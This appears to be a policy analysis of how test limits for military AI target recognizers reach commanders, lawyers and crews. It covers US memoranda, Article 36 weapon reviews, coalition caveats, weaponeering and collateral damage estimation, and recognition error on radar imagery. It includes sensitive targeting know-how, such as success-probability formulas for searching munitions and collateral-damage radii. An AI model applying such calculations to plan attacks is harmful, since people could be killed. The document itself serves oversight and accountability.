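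In the June memorandum, the White House wants agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods within 120 days, and a curriculum to keep staff informed about AI's capabilities and limitations. The memorandum defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions", which fits the idea of a validity limit well. However, its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, and a commander could mistake "robust" for permission to use a model anywhere. Testers can show that a model is robust in snow only by testing it in snow, and once they have shown this, snow should be included in the model's validity limit.

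US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in a letter how the updated directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He warned that an enemy might trigger such attacks by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and questioned whether 90 days left enough time for analysis. The Patriot shootdowns support the concern about friendly fire, but in that case the Army had years to act on what its testers knew, so a longer deadline helps only if someone uses it to pass the findings on.

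Congress and the Pentagon are also changing who does the testing. A Senate panel has approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Section 917 of the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line, career fields and authority to conduct operational tests, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports. The provision is only in the Senate's bill and may not become law.

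Hegseth has started Project Agincourt to create a similar Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. Vincent reports that creating the command requires authorization by law, whereas the National Law Review says the president can create it under existing law, though some of its planned buying powers may need legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the available authorities if Congress does not act.

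The National Law Review expects a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. Combining them could remove several of the handovers in the table, since the people who found that a recognizer fails at steep angles could teach that to crews the following week. But testing would be less independent, because an organization under orders to field drones quickly would be judging whether its own drones are ready. It would have a reason to treat "not tested" as "no problem found".

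"Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale," the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, but it seldom reveals what every object in view was, and nobody can calculate a false alarm rate without knowing that. A competition shows which of two recognizers did better that day. Either can yield a validity limit only if someone records the conditions and afterwards establishes what the objects were. West and Strasiser also want each regional commander to choose a different mix of systems, since the Pacific and Europe differ. A recognizer's limit may matter more in one region than in another, and each headquarters would need someone able to work that out.

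A successor to Directive 3000.09 would have to assign responsibilities to the new command. The 2023 text requires Special Operations Command, like the services, to test weapons, write TTPs and certify operators, while other combatant commands are responsible mainly for using weapons properly. If the new command tests and buys weapons but isn't given the same duties as the services, the services would still have to train crews and write TTPs based on tests the new command had run.

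## Legal weapon reviews and national caveats: conditions set by each state

Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces, but most countries have a treaty duty to examine whether a new weapon is lawful. Their lawyers can approve a weapon for some uses and rule out others, which can give a validity limit legal force. Each state sets its own conditions, so allies who buy the same recognizer may have to use it differently, and a coalition commander must then plan around each ally's conditions.

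### What a weapon review decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires any party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapon review. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

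Reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use. They need not consider every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully, even an ordinary rifle if a soldier shoots a prisoner with it. A rifle's expected use is easy to describe, but the description for a recognizer has to include where it will be used, what it will be used to find and who will check its outputs. This is because its errors depend on the location and the targets, and the harm from those errors depends on who checks them. If a force expects to use the recognizer over towns but testers tried it only over farmland, the reviewer has no evidence of how it performs over towns.

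*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2006) advises reviewers to consider how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is. It also notes that a weapon may pass the review when used in one way and fail when used in another.

For a recognizer, the most important legal test is probably the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Bruun, Bo and Goussac explain in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) that the ban covers any weapon that a force cannot direct at a specific military objective. The rule sets no acceptable error rate, so a lawyer can't look up whether detecting 92% of launchers and misidentifying 3% of other vehicles as launchers is good enough.

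Even those two figures wouldn't be enough, because the share of false targets also depends on how common launchers are. So the lawyer also needs to know where the force expects to use the weapon, which a test report won't include.

Two competent lawyers may also reach different conclusions from the same report. Bruun and colleagues drew on UN discussions and a workshop with 27 legal experts, and found disagreement about the phrase "specific military objective". Some thought it could cover a class of targets, such as all launchers of one type. Others thought that an autonomous weapon must be directed at one particular target. On the stricter reading, a weapon that searches an area for any launcher is unlawful however well its recognizer performs. States broadly agreed that users must know something about how a weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings, but they did not agree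 on how much or how far in advance.

### Approval with conditions

Under the Red Cross guide, a reviewing authority that finds a weapon would be unlawful in some circumstances can still approve it with restrictions on its use, or require changes to the weapon first. Any restrictions should go into the ROE or operating procedures. A hypothetical approval for the launcher recognizer, mounted on an armed drone, might contain these conditions.

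| Condition | Where it would have to go | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only launcher types A and B | ROE and the list of approved targets | Commander and intelligence staff |
| Do not use over built-up areas | The manual's limitations chapter, then the mission order | Planner and crew |
| An operator selects every target | A software setting that disables automatic attack | Program office, before delivery |
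| Operators have practiced rejecting false alarms | The training course and its certificate | Weapons school |
| Version 4.2 only | The record that authorizes each software release | Program office |

The software setting is the most dependable of these, but it works only for conditions that a machine can check. The approval would normally go back to the office that requested it, usually the one buying the weapon. Someone there has to send five conditions to several places, and an officer whose job is to deliver drones on time may not see the ROE as part of that job.

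States have described several of these routes. Sweden has had a standing review body since 1974, now called the Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects. If a weapon fails review, the Delegation urges the agency responsible to change the design, consider an alternative or limit how forces use the weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* suggests that reviewers may also advise on training, doctrine and ROE for the weapon. In Britain, Ministry of Defence lawyers advise at several stages of a purchase, so they can ask for changes before the design is final.

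Australia has described the fullest route for these limits. *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a government paper for UN talks, sets out a series of controls that starts with the law and the weapon's design, continues through testing, training, ROE and targeting directives, and ends with an evaluation after use. A limit found in testing could in principle pass along the whole series. The paper describes how the system should work but does not trace an actual condition from a review to a crew.

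Where these procedures use "urge" or "advise", they leave the decision to somebody else. An American reviewer who finds a weapon illegal can stop its purchase, but the same reviewer's suggestion about training has no effect until a military service adopts it. A validity limit is more likely to appear as a suggestion, because poor performance in snow, for example, seldom makes a weapon illegal.

Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works because states almost never publish completed reviews. The exceptions mostly concern simple weapons, such as the combat shotgun in W. Hays Parks's review, which the US Army journal *The Army Lawyer* printed in 1997. No state appears to have published a full review of a weapon with a learned recognizer. Outsiders therefore don't know how often reviewers attach conditions, whether those conditions are based on test data or on general caution, or how many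 reach a crew. They also can't compare two states' reviews of the same weapon.

A state that keeps its reviews secret could still publish how many approvals carried conditions in a given year and how many of those conditions later appeared in a manual or an order. Publishing these counts would not help an enemy.

### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

The Pentagon recently set out to make reviews faster for one kind of weapon. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems, which find small drones and jam them or shoot them down. The department's press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, describes these provisions:

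- Lawyers should generally finish a required legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and the department's components share completed reviews.
- Services rely on a completed weapons safety review when the system, its configuration and the "use case" all stay the same. They review again only if a material change brings a new risk.
- Officials must use relevant earlier approvals, test data and safety measures to speed up comparable decisions.

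The earlier approval or test may come from another service, a combatant command or a different federal agency, according to ExecutiveGov.

A lawyer can read a test report in 10 days, but that is too little time to arrange a test in snow. A lawyer who finds a gap in the data could argue that the 10 days haven't begun because the necessary information hasn't arrived, or could approve the system only for the tested conditions. The memorandum supports the second option, because it tells officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. A quick approval that states its conditions could be more useful to a crew than a slower one that states none.

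ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memorandum, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive legal review. This makes sense for a microphone that detects propeller noise. But if the output of a camera with a recognizer determines what a gun on the same base fires at, a misclassification does as much harm as a fault in the gun. A review of the gun would have to include the camera's error rates, or nobody would examine them.

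The memorandum could also make limits easier to find. It makes Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, a repository for technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The quoted passage concerns weapon safety reviews, and it is unclear whether a planner at a base could consult those files.

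Under Hegseth's corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, components send completed legal reviews to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal advisor. The corrected copy also dropped a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular deputy general counsel (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to a footnote, the new version was issued to remove references to that official's post, so the change may be purely administrative. In both versions, the known instructions send the review up to lawyers, and none requires its conditions to be passed on to a crew.

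### When a new place is a new use case

Published accounts of the memorandum don't define "use case". A new place should count as a new use case if its operating conditions differ from the tested ones in a way that could change the error rates or the harm that an error does. This definition is better than a broad one such as "protecting a base from small drones", which would cover nearly every American base, or a narrow one that makes every base a separate case, which would prevent anyone from reusing a review.

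In a hypothetical example, testers try a counter-drone camera at a desert airfield, where it mistakes 2% of passing birds for drones. About 100 birds pass each day, so the operator gets about two false alarms a day. The service then installs the camera at a naval base where 3,000 gulls pass each day. At 2%, the operator there would get 60 false alarms a day, though the true rate could be higher or lower because the desert test included no gulls. The system, configuration and task are unchanged, but an operator who gets 60 false alarms a day may stop checking them properly.

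The exception for material changes doesn't fully solve this problem. It applies when a change "creates a new risk", and only testing the camera on gulls can show whether the gulls create one. To address this, officials could ask anyone who wants to reuse a review for a one-page list of the tested conditions beside those at the new site. Any mismatch would lead to either a condition in the approval or a short local test. According to ExecutiveGov, Task Force 401 adopted standard testing guidelines in March 2026, which should make results from different sites easier to compare.

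The surroundings can also change while the equipment stays in place. Smith (2026) reports in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* that Hegseth signed guidance in December 2025 that stopped tying defensive action strictly to a base's boundaries. A system tested over a runway might now engage objects over neighboring houses. The guidance also gave base commanders 60 days to issue local operating procedures, which are an obvious place to set local limits. The naval base's procedures could require a second sensor to confirm any object that approaches from the harbor.

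A change in who uses an approved weapon can matter as much as a change in where it is used. In February 2026, US border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, used a laser weapon borrowed from the Pentagon against metallic party balloons that they mistook for drug cartels' drones, according to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article does not establish whether software or a person made the mistake, or what training the officers had received. The incident came before the memorandum, but it shows why an approval for soldiers shouldn't automatically cover another agency.

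### The argument that delay is a risk

Hegseth argues for speed because a base without an approved system is exposed for as long as the review lasts. He wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Reviewers have a reason to be slow, since they may be blamed for approving a bad weapon but rarely for a drone attack that a good one might have stopped. Dhahran supports the case for speed, because Patriot's corrected software arrived there a day after the Scud attack.

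But the risk of delay has to be weighed against the risk of use, which depends heavily on what happens when a weapon engages the wrong target. A jammer aimed at a gull may do no harm except interfere with other radio signals, while a gun aimed at the same gull sends rounds over the fence. The naval base might sensibly accept 60 false alarms a day with the jammer but refuse to connect the gun, even if the threat from drones is the same.

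The memorandum's paperwork requirements favor approval. Anyone who denies a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. Vincent reports that, under the corrected copy, officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". If they don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. The published accounts don't mention an equivalent record of the untested conditions an official accepts by approving a request. Adding one line to each approval to record those conditions would correct this imbalance without slowing the process.

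Lawyers can still refuse because, according to the press release, the memorandum doesn't authorize violations of law or compromises to public safety, and it leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged. Limits already in those rules therefore remain in force, but a limit found only in a test report depends on an official who has 30 days to act.

### National caveats in Afghanistan and Libya

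Even a thorough American review would not settle the legal questions for an ally, because states that join a coalition put their forces under its commander but keep their own legal duties and ultimate control over their troops. One country's conditions usually enter another country's plan through national caveats, which are restrictions that a state places on what its forces may do within the coalition.

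The NATO-led force in Afghanistan operated under dozens of caveats at once. Some confined a contingent to one region, and others barred it from combat except in self-defense. Auerswald and Saideman (2014), in *NATO in Afghanistan*, attribute much of the variation to domestic politics. Multiparty governments tended to impose tighter restrictions than presidents or single-party cabinets. Most of the caveats were therefore not based on equipment tests, but they show what happens when a commander has to work with conditions that differ by country.

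A NATO commander couldn't overrule a national caveat, even in an emergency when the nearest available troops belonged to a country that had forbidden them to cross a provincial boundary. States declared many caveats in writing, but others were unwritten, and headquarters staff might learn of one only when a contingent declined a task. Similarly, if a state didn't disclose a validity limit, the staff would learn of it only when the commander needed the recognizer.

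One German restriction covered information as well as troops. When the German parliament sent Tornado reconnaissance jets to Afghanistan in 2007, its mandate allowed their results to go to Operation Enduring Freedom, the separate US-led counterterrorism campaign, only if the NATO operation or the safety of its forces required it. This is a useful precedent for recognizers, because their output can be shared far beyond the drone that carries them.

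In air campaigns, a state often places an officer in the coalition's operations center with the power to refuse targets on its behalf. Airmen call this officer a red card holder. *Precision and Purpose* (2015), a RAND study edited by Karl Mueller, describes how NATO's 2011 air campaign over Libya relied on this arrangement. Only eight of the alliance's 28 members attacked targets on the ground. The Netherlands and Sweden, which was not then a member, sent fighters that patrolled but did not bomb. Planners had to match each target to a country willing to strike it.

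The red card holder sees a target before the aircraft attacks it, knows the national rules and can refuse the target, so the post is a promising place to apply a validity limit. An officer with the national weapon review could refuse a target because a recognizer had identified it outside the conditions in which the recognizer was tested. The officer would need to know that a recognizer had made the identification, which version it was and what the ground around the target looked like. A list of targets with only coordinates and a description such as "rocket launcher" would not be enough.

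Refusals can also come later, as in the first week of the Libyan campaign, when Canadian pilots broke off an attack on an airfield because they judged the risk to civilians too high. Although pilots can see people near a runway, they usually can't tell when a target's label came from an untested camera angle.

### One recognizer, two approvals

Suppose two allies, A and B, both fly drones with version 4.2 of the invented launcher recognizer. Country A's approval permits its use only over open farmland and requires a second source to confirm each launcher before an attack. Country B has paid for its own test in villages, where the model detected 85 of 100 launchers and misidentified 8% of other vehicles as launchers. B's approval permits use over farmland and villages if an operator selects each target, and doesn't require a second source.

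A and B differ over villages because of evidence, and A could remove that difference by studying B's test. They differ over the second source because A takes a stricter view of the precautions the law requires, and more testing might not change that. A coalition staff that knew only that A was "more cautious" couldn't tell which restriction was open to negotiation.

The coalition's headquarters wants to search a valley that is three quarters farmland and one quarter villages. It would do better to draw a control measure around each village and assign those areas to B's drones and the farmland to A's than to impose the stricter conditions on everyone, which would leave the villages unsearched by any recognizer. The mission order must then preserve this division when plans change. If a fault grounds B's drones, a duty officer might send A's instead, since the aircraft and software are identical.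 The order should state beforehand that A's drones may film the villages but that A's crews may not request an attack there based on the recognizer's output.

The case is harder when B's drone marks a launcher in a village and sends the coordinates to A's artillery. A's gunners haven't used a recognizer, so A's approval, read literally, doesn't apply to them. Yet they would be attacking on evidence that A's reviewer had ruled out. To prevent this, A's caveat should cover any target whose identification depends on the recognizer outside A's approved conditions, whichever country operates it. B should then send the software version and background type with the coordinates.

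The staff would gain almost nothing by using A's copy of the recognizer to check B's video for A's second condition, because the same software makes the same mistakes on the same images. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vehicles on a farmland road are launchers. The recognizer makes about 46 correct calls and 28 false ones, and a second copy would repeat all of them. If a radar or other source confirms 90% of real launchers and wrongly confirms 10% of other vehicles, and its errors are unrelated to the recognizer's, about 41 correct calls and three false ones remain. A's caveat should therefore specify a different kind of source, or a hurried staff officer may count the second drone as independent confirmation.

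### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

The crews most exposed to an ally's limits may have no say in them. In 2003, an American battery following its own classification criteria and ROE shot down the British Tornado, killing its crew. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down the three American F-15Es. All six aircrew ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident, according to CENTCOM.

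No official finding on the cause appears to be public. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three aircraft as losses to friendly fire, relying on CENTCOM's original statement. It cites a Pentagon inspector general's report, but that report assessed losses from April to June and so would not have covered these aircraft. *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a press account of who fired, but that account depends on unnamed sources, and CENTCOM declined to comment on it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a recognizer, an IFF failure or a mismatch between the allies' procedures played any part until one of the two governments publishes its findings.

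## Weaponeering: where planners already use test data

A legal condition or a warning in a manual works only if a planner remembers to apply it. Planners already get other test results in a way that relies less on memory. When they choose a bomb for a bridge, their software bases its answer on test figures for the bomb's accuracy and the damage it does. Armed forces call this weaponeering, which means calculating which weapon to use, how many, and how to deliver them to produce a stated effect on a target. A recognizer's error rates could reach planners in the same way, except that weaponeering usually begins after somebody has decided what the target is.

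### From the test range into the software

In the United States the figures come from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which the Pentagon chartered in 1968. It began by writing the Joint Munition Effectiveness Manuals, the department's only source of effectiveness data for non-nuclear weapons. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a chapter of the Pentagon test office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), lists three kinds of data in them:

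- weapon characteristics, including how the warhead does its damage and how reliably the weapon works
- target vulnerability, meaning how easily each kind of damage disables a given target
- delivery accuracy, meaning how close to the target the weapon lands

Planners now use the manuals mostly as software. They combine these data in the JMEM Weaponeering System to find the aimpoint, the delivery conditions and the number of weapons that will produce the effect the commander wants. A connected program measures the target's coordinates and estimates the harm to civilians nearby. The group's tools have about 18,000 accounts, some of them in allied forces, and planners don't need to have read a test report to use them.

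None of the three kinds of data covers recognition. An invented example shows what the omission does. Suppose a missile works in 95% of launches, hits in 80% of the launches in which it works, and disables a rocket launcher in 90% of its hits. The chance that one missile succeeds is

P = 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68.

If n missiles fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, which comes to 90% for two. Planners will therefore advise a commander who asks for a 90% chance to fire two missiles. But if the vehicle has been misidentified and is actually a timber truck, the second missile doesn't correct the error and only makes the truck's destruction more likely.

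This chain should begin with recognition, the probability that the object is what the planner thinks it is. That probability may be only 62% when launchers are rare among the traffic, as it was for the invented recognizer on a road with 50 launchers among 1,000 vehicles. The chance of disabling a launcher is then 0.62 × 0.90, or 56%, and firing more missiles cannot raise it above 62%.

Two features of the existing system, its weather adjustments and its deadline for data, would suit a recognizer well. The group's planning tool for laser weapons downloads weather files for the location and adjusts its predictions, and a similar check could compare the forecast with the "no rain" entry in a recognizer's limit. In its report for fiscal 2005, DOT&E wrote that its oversight ensured that users had effectiveness data by the time a weapon entered service. Under the same deadline, planners would receive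 a recognizer's error rates along with the software.

The group also collects mission reports, video and weaponeering data from real strikes, partly to check its tools. These records can show whether a bomb did the predicted damage to a vehicle. The weaponeering software does not predict whether the vehicle was a launcher, so the records cannot be used to check the software on that point.

### Collateral damage estimation

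The method for estimating harm to civilians goes further, because its results come with restrictions on how to carry out the attack. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) describes the method, but some details may have changed, since a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a later edition, dated July 2024. Analysts qualify through a five-day course.

For each weapon, the coordinating group publishes a radius within which the risk to people or buildings is unacceptable. The radius allows for the reach of the warhead's effects and for two location errors: how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint, and how far the aimpoint may be from the target's true position. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6 m and 8 m give a total of 10 m. An analyst draws the radius around the target and looks for homes, schools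 and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next of five levels, with a more refined analysis and generally more restrictions on the weapon.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a farmhouse stands 90 m from the target and the radius at the third level is 120 m. At the fourth level the warhead must burst below ground or inside the target building, and the radius shrinks to 50 m. The estimate is now low, but only for an attack with a delayed fuze, so the planner must give the crew that setting. The radius comes from test results, but the crew can follow the resulting instruction without knowing anything about blast physics.

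The instruction treats recognition much less rigorously. It lists five questions to answer before any attack, and the first is whether someone has positively identified the target. A footnote to that question cites operational feedback that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, but it gives no numbers and doesn't separate human mistakes from software errors. If the footnote is right, most of the accidental harm arises at a step before the careful calculations about fragments and fuzes begin. When a recognizer picks the wrong vehicle 300 m from the real launcher, the 10 m total error doesn't include that mistake, and the analyst will produce a sound estimate around the wrong aimpoint.

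Even for blast, the method handles unusual terrain poorly. Its data generally assume rolling ground with soft soil, and the instruction states that in flat, open country the effects can reach significantly farther than the published radius. It says commanders should account for unusual conditions but doesn't specify how much to add to the radius. A stronger provision requires someone to tell the commander, aloud or on the graphic, about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any technique used to reduce the damage. Extending that duty to identification would take one sentence, such as "The recognizer that identified this vehicle has not been tested in villages."

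### How radar researchers defined operating conditions

A planning table for recognition would need an entry for every condition that changes the error rates. American researchers worked on a list of these conditions in the 1990s, in the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program (MSTAR). The program has ended, but its terms and its radar images of ten types of military vehicle are still in use. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, tests a new method on those images.

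In the "standard operating condition", the training images look down at the vehicles from an angle of 17 degrees and the test images from 15, so the two sets are very similar. Larger departures are "extended operating conditions". *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) sorts them into three groups:

- sensor: viewing angle from above, direction around the vehicle, image noise
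- target: version of the vehicle and how its crew has configured it
- environment: the scene, and anything that hides part of the vehicle

The program's researchers saw early why the list mattered. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, noted that a recognizer which compares targets with measured reference images is limited to the situations those images cover. They hoped to overcome this limit with computer models that predict how a vehicle will look in a new situation. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997), in *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*, proposed performance measures that encourage testers to consider how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions the models cover. Most later networks learn from examples, so the limit Keydel, Lee and Moore described applies to them too.

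Accuracy on the MSTAR images stayed high at first as the viewing angle changed, then fell sharply. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, reports average accuracy across published methods of 98.15% at 30 degrees and 76.32% at 45. These averages make the methods look better than they are, because the usual version of this test has only three types of vehicle, so a random guess is right a third of the time. They still show the danger of extending a figure past the tested range, since the average at 30 degrees gives no indication of the drop at 45.

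More recent work casts doubt on the standard score itself. Shaya trained a modern network on the MSTAR images and got 99.1% under the standard condition. Here too, the ground alone was often enough to identify the vehicle. A network that saw only a thin frame of ground around the edge of each image scored 73.3%, against 10% for guessing. Other researchers had reported the same weakness in 2004 and 2005. If a planning tool stored "99%" for these vehicles, that figure would partly reflect the ground they were parked on.

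Shaya's tests on newer images of civilian vehicles also suggest that a tool should not rate a recognizer by how many viewing angles its training covered. A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71.0% on images taken at 45 degrees. When Shaya replaced half of the training images with images taken at 15 degrees, that score fell to 63.9%. The result might differ with far more images at every angle, but confirming that would require test scores.

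### A weapon with one shot

So far a person has chosen the target and the software has worked out how to hit it. Some weapons search for themselves. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, studied munitions under development at the time that would fly over an area and attack the first object they recognized as a target. Jacques wrote the chance of success as a product:

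P(success) = P(encounter) × P(clear view) × P(target report) × P(kill)

P(kill) comes from ordinary weaponeering. P(target report) is the recognizer's detection rate, which testers can measure by flying the sensor over known vehicles while it stays attached to an aircraft. P(encounter) depends on false alarms as well as geometry, because a munition that has dived on a tractor can't go on to reach a launcher two fields away.

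Suppose one target lies at random in an area A, among false targets scattered at random with density d. A false target is any object similar enough to confuse the recognizer. The munition attacks each false target it meets with probability q, its false alarm rate, and recognizes the real target with probability p. The formula follows in four steps.

1. By the time the munition has searched an area a, it has passed about d·a false targets and would on average have attacked q·d·a of them.
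2. For randomly scattered objects, the chance that it has attacked none so far is exp(−qda).
3. The real target is equally likely to be anywhere, so the chance of reaching it is the average of exp(−qda) over all values of a from 0 to A, which is (1 − exp(−qdA))/(qdA).
4. The munition must then recognize the target, so

P(right object) = p (1 − exp(−qdA))/(qdA).

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) added the chance of attacking a wrong object, which is 1 − P(right object) − (1 − p) exp(−qdA). The last term is the chance that the munition misses the target and finishes its search without attacking anything.

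In an example with invented values, a munition recognizes 95% of targets and searches an area with ten false targets on average. The two false alarm rates might be for open farmland and the edge of a town.

| False alarm rate q | Attacks the right object | Attacks a wrong object | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.20 | 41% | 58% | 1% |

The detection rate is 95% in both rows, so a planner who saw only that figure would have no reason to treat the two places differently. Near the town, though, the munition is more likely to attack a wrong object than the right one. Using the mean false alarm rate of 0.125 for both places would not solve this, because the formula then gives 54%, which is about 21 points too low for the farmland and 13 too high for the town.

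Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found false attacks per square kilometer to be the most critical factor in these weapons' success. That rate is the product q·d. Testers can measure only q, so the planner has to supply d for the place in question. Jacques expected far fewer false attacks when looking for a Scud launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection. Kish and colleagues thought planners could get d from the enemy's order of battle, and Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, called the necessary intelligence readily available. Both views seem optimistic, because an order of battle lists enemy units but not tractors and timber trucks.

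Testers and planners must also count the same things. Suppose a test includes 1,800 non-target vehicles, of which 600 are trucks, and all 54 false alarms are trucks. The false alarm rate is 3% per non-target vehicle or 9% per truck. A planner can apply the 3% to a count of all non-target vehicles or the 9% to a count of trucks, but applying the 3% to a count of trucks would predict only a third of the false attacks.

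A planner can trade missed targets against false attacks by adjusting the recognizer's threshold, which sets how closely an object must match before the munition attacks. Kish and colleagues worked an example with 25 false targets expected in the search area. The threshold that gave the best chance of attacking the right object, 53.5%, also gave a 31.8% chance of attacking a wrong one. When they capped the chance of a wrong attack at 20%, the chance of a right one fell only to 48.3%. A commander could state such a cap in an order, but whether a given threshold meets it depends on the number of false targets in the area. With 50 instead of 25, their formulas give a 35% chance of a wrong attack at the threshold that had met the 20% cap.

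The cap would also fail if the recognizer performed worse than expected. Kish and colleagues describe its ability to separate targets from false targets with a single number, which they say depends on the algorithm, speed, height and viewing angle but which they hold fixed in all their examples. A planner with no test data from the intended viewing angle would have to guess that number.

Requiring two munitions to agree before either attacks can raise or lower the chance of success. In one of Jacques's examples with frequent false attacks, this rule raised it from 14% to 38%. With few false attacks and a more lethal warhead, the rule lowered it slightly, from 72% to 70%, because both munitions had to recognize the real target. These results assume that the two munitions make independent mistakes, but an example in Jacques's paper shows why they may not. In it, three kinds of false target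 have false alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, mixed so that the average is 10%. If one munition mistakes an object for a target, the object is probably of a confusing kind, so the chance that a second munition makes the same mistake is 14.5% rather than 10%.

The model leaves out that real vehicles cluster along roads and in yards, that a launcher may move during the search, and that intelligence placing a launcher in the area may be wrong. It also leaves out cases with several real targets, where false alarms reduce the chance of success less because a munition that misses one target may find another. A planner would need to know these things about a place too, so a single planning figure is still inadequate.

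### What the tool should return when it has no data

Suppose a planner asks the tool how likely a searching munition is to attack the right object in a village, but testers have tried the recognizer only over farmland. The easiest response to program is to subtract a penalty from the farmland figure. Collateral damage analysts already use similar cautious defaults. They treat people in a tent of unknown material as if they were outdoors, and may base the radius on the weakest building near a target. These defaults are sound because walls are known to protect people better than canvas, whereas nobody knows in advance how much worse a recognizer will do in a village.

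A fixed penalty can be far off. In Shaya's results, scores at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle averaged 57% but ranged from 36.7% to 72.5%, depending on the angles involved. Penalties make sense where testers have measured how the error grows and know why it does, as with the clock in the Patriot computer.

Giving a range is more honest, if there is evidence for its ends. For the munition with p = 0.95 and ten false targets, letting q take any value from 0 to 1 gives a chance of attacking the right object anywhere from 95% down to 9.5%. A commander can't plan with a range that wide, and one in a hurry may just take the middle. But if testers have tried the recognizer in three other villages and found false alarm rates of 5%, 8% and 12%, the tool could return 55% to 75% for a fourth village, with a note that the true figure may lie outside this range because only three villages were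 tested.

If no villages were tested, the tool should not give a number for one. The collateral damage method provides a precedent for this too. It doesn't address cluster munitions or unguided extended-range artillery shells beyond its third level, partly because the shells' errors grow so much with distance.

Planners dislike a blank result and may get around it, most simply by entering "farmland" for a village with fields around it. The tool should therefore take the background from a map where it can and record any change the planner makes. It should also show the planner what to do next. In fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E, the coordinating group's experts sent seven packages of analysis to support operations. They are also developing a way to use data on similar targets where laser test data is missing. Experts might find a tested place that resembles the village, but it is hard to judge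 what counts as similar for a recognizer, because the network may respond to a difference in the ground that nobody noticed between two villages that look alike to a person.

Commanders will object that a refusal could get people killed if a launcher is about to fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction addresses a similar complaint by warning against using a damage estimate as the sole reason to delay fire on a legal military target. That argument is weaker for recognition, because the untested recognizer can't establish whether the vehicle is a legal military target. The commander could also still attack a launcher that a scout or a second kind of sensor had identified.

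The instruction also offers a way to handle cases where no other source is available. When expected civilian casualties exceed a limit in the ROE, the target becomes "sensitive", and the decision may have to go to a higher level of command. A force could treat "no recognition data" the same way. The higher headquarters wouldn't know the false alarm rate either, but it might be able to send another drone.

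## Rules of engagement and the reported use of Lavender in Gaza: from an error rate to a permission

A unit's ROE may permit an attack on a village even when the planning tool gives no figure for it. Governments keep most real ROE secret, but two public handbooks explain how officers write them. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a menu of model rules that any country can adapt. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law, the institute behind the handbook, was still assigning it to students in 2023, according to its *Provisional programme ROE23* (2023). The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) covers American practice.

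### From the mission to the soldier's card

Cole and colleagues suggest that a cell of operations officers, lawyers, policy advisers and specialists in land, sea or air warfare draft the rules of engagement.

1. The cell studies the mission and lists its tasks.
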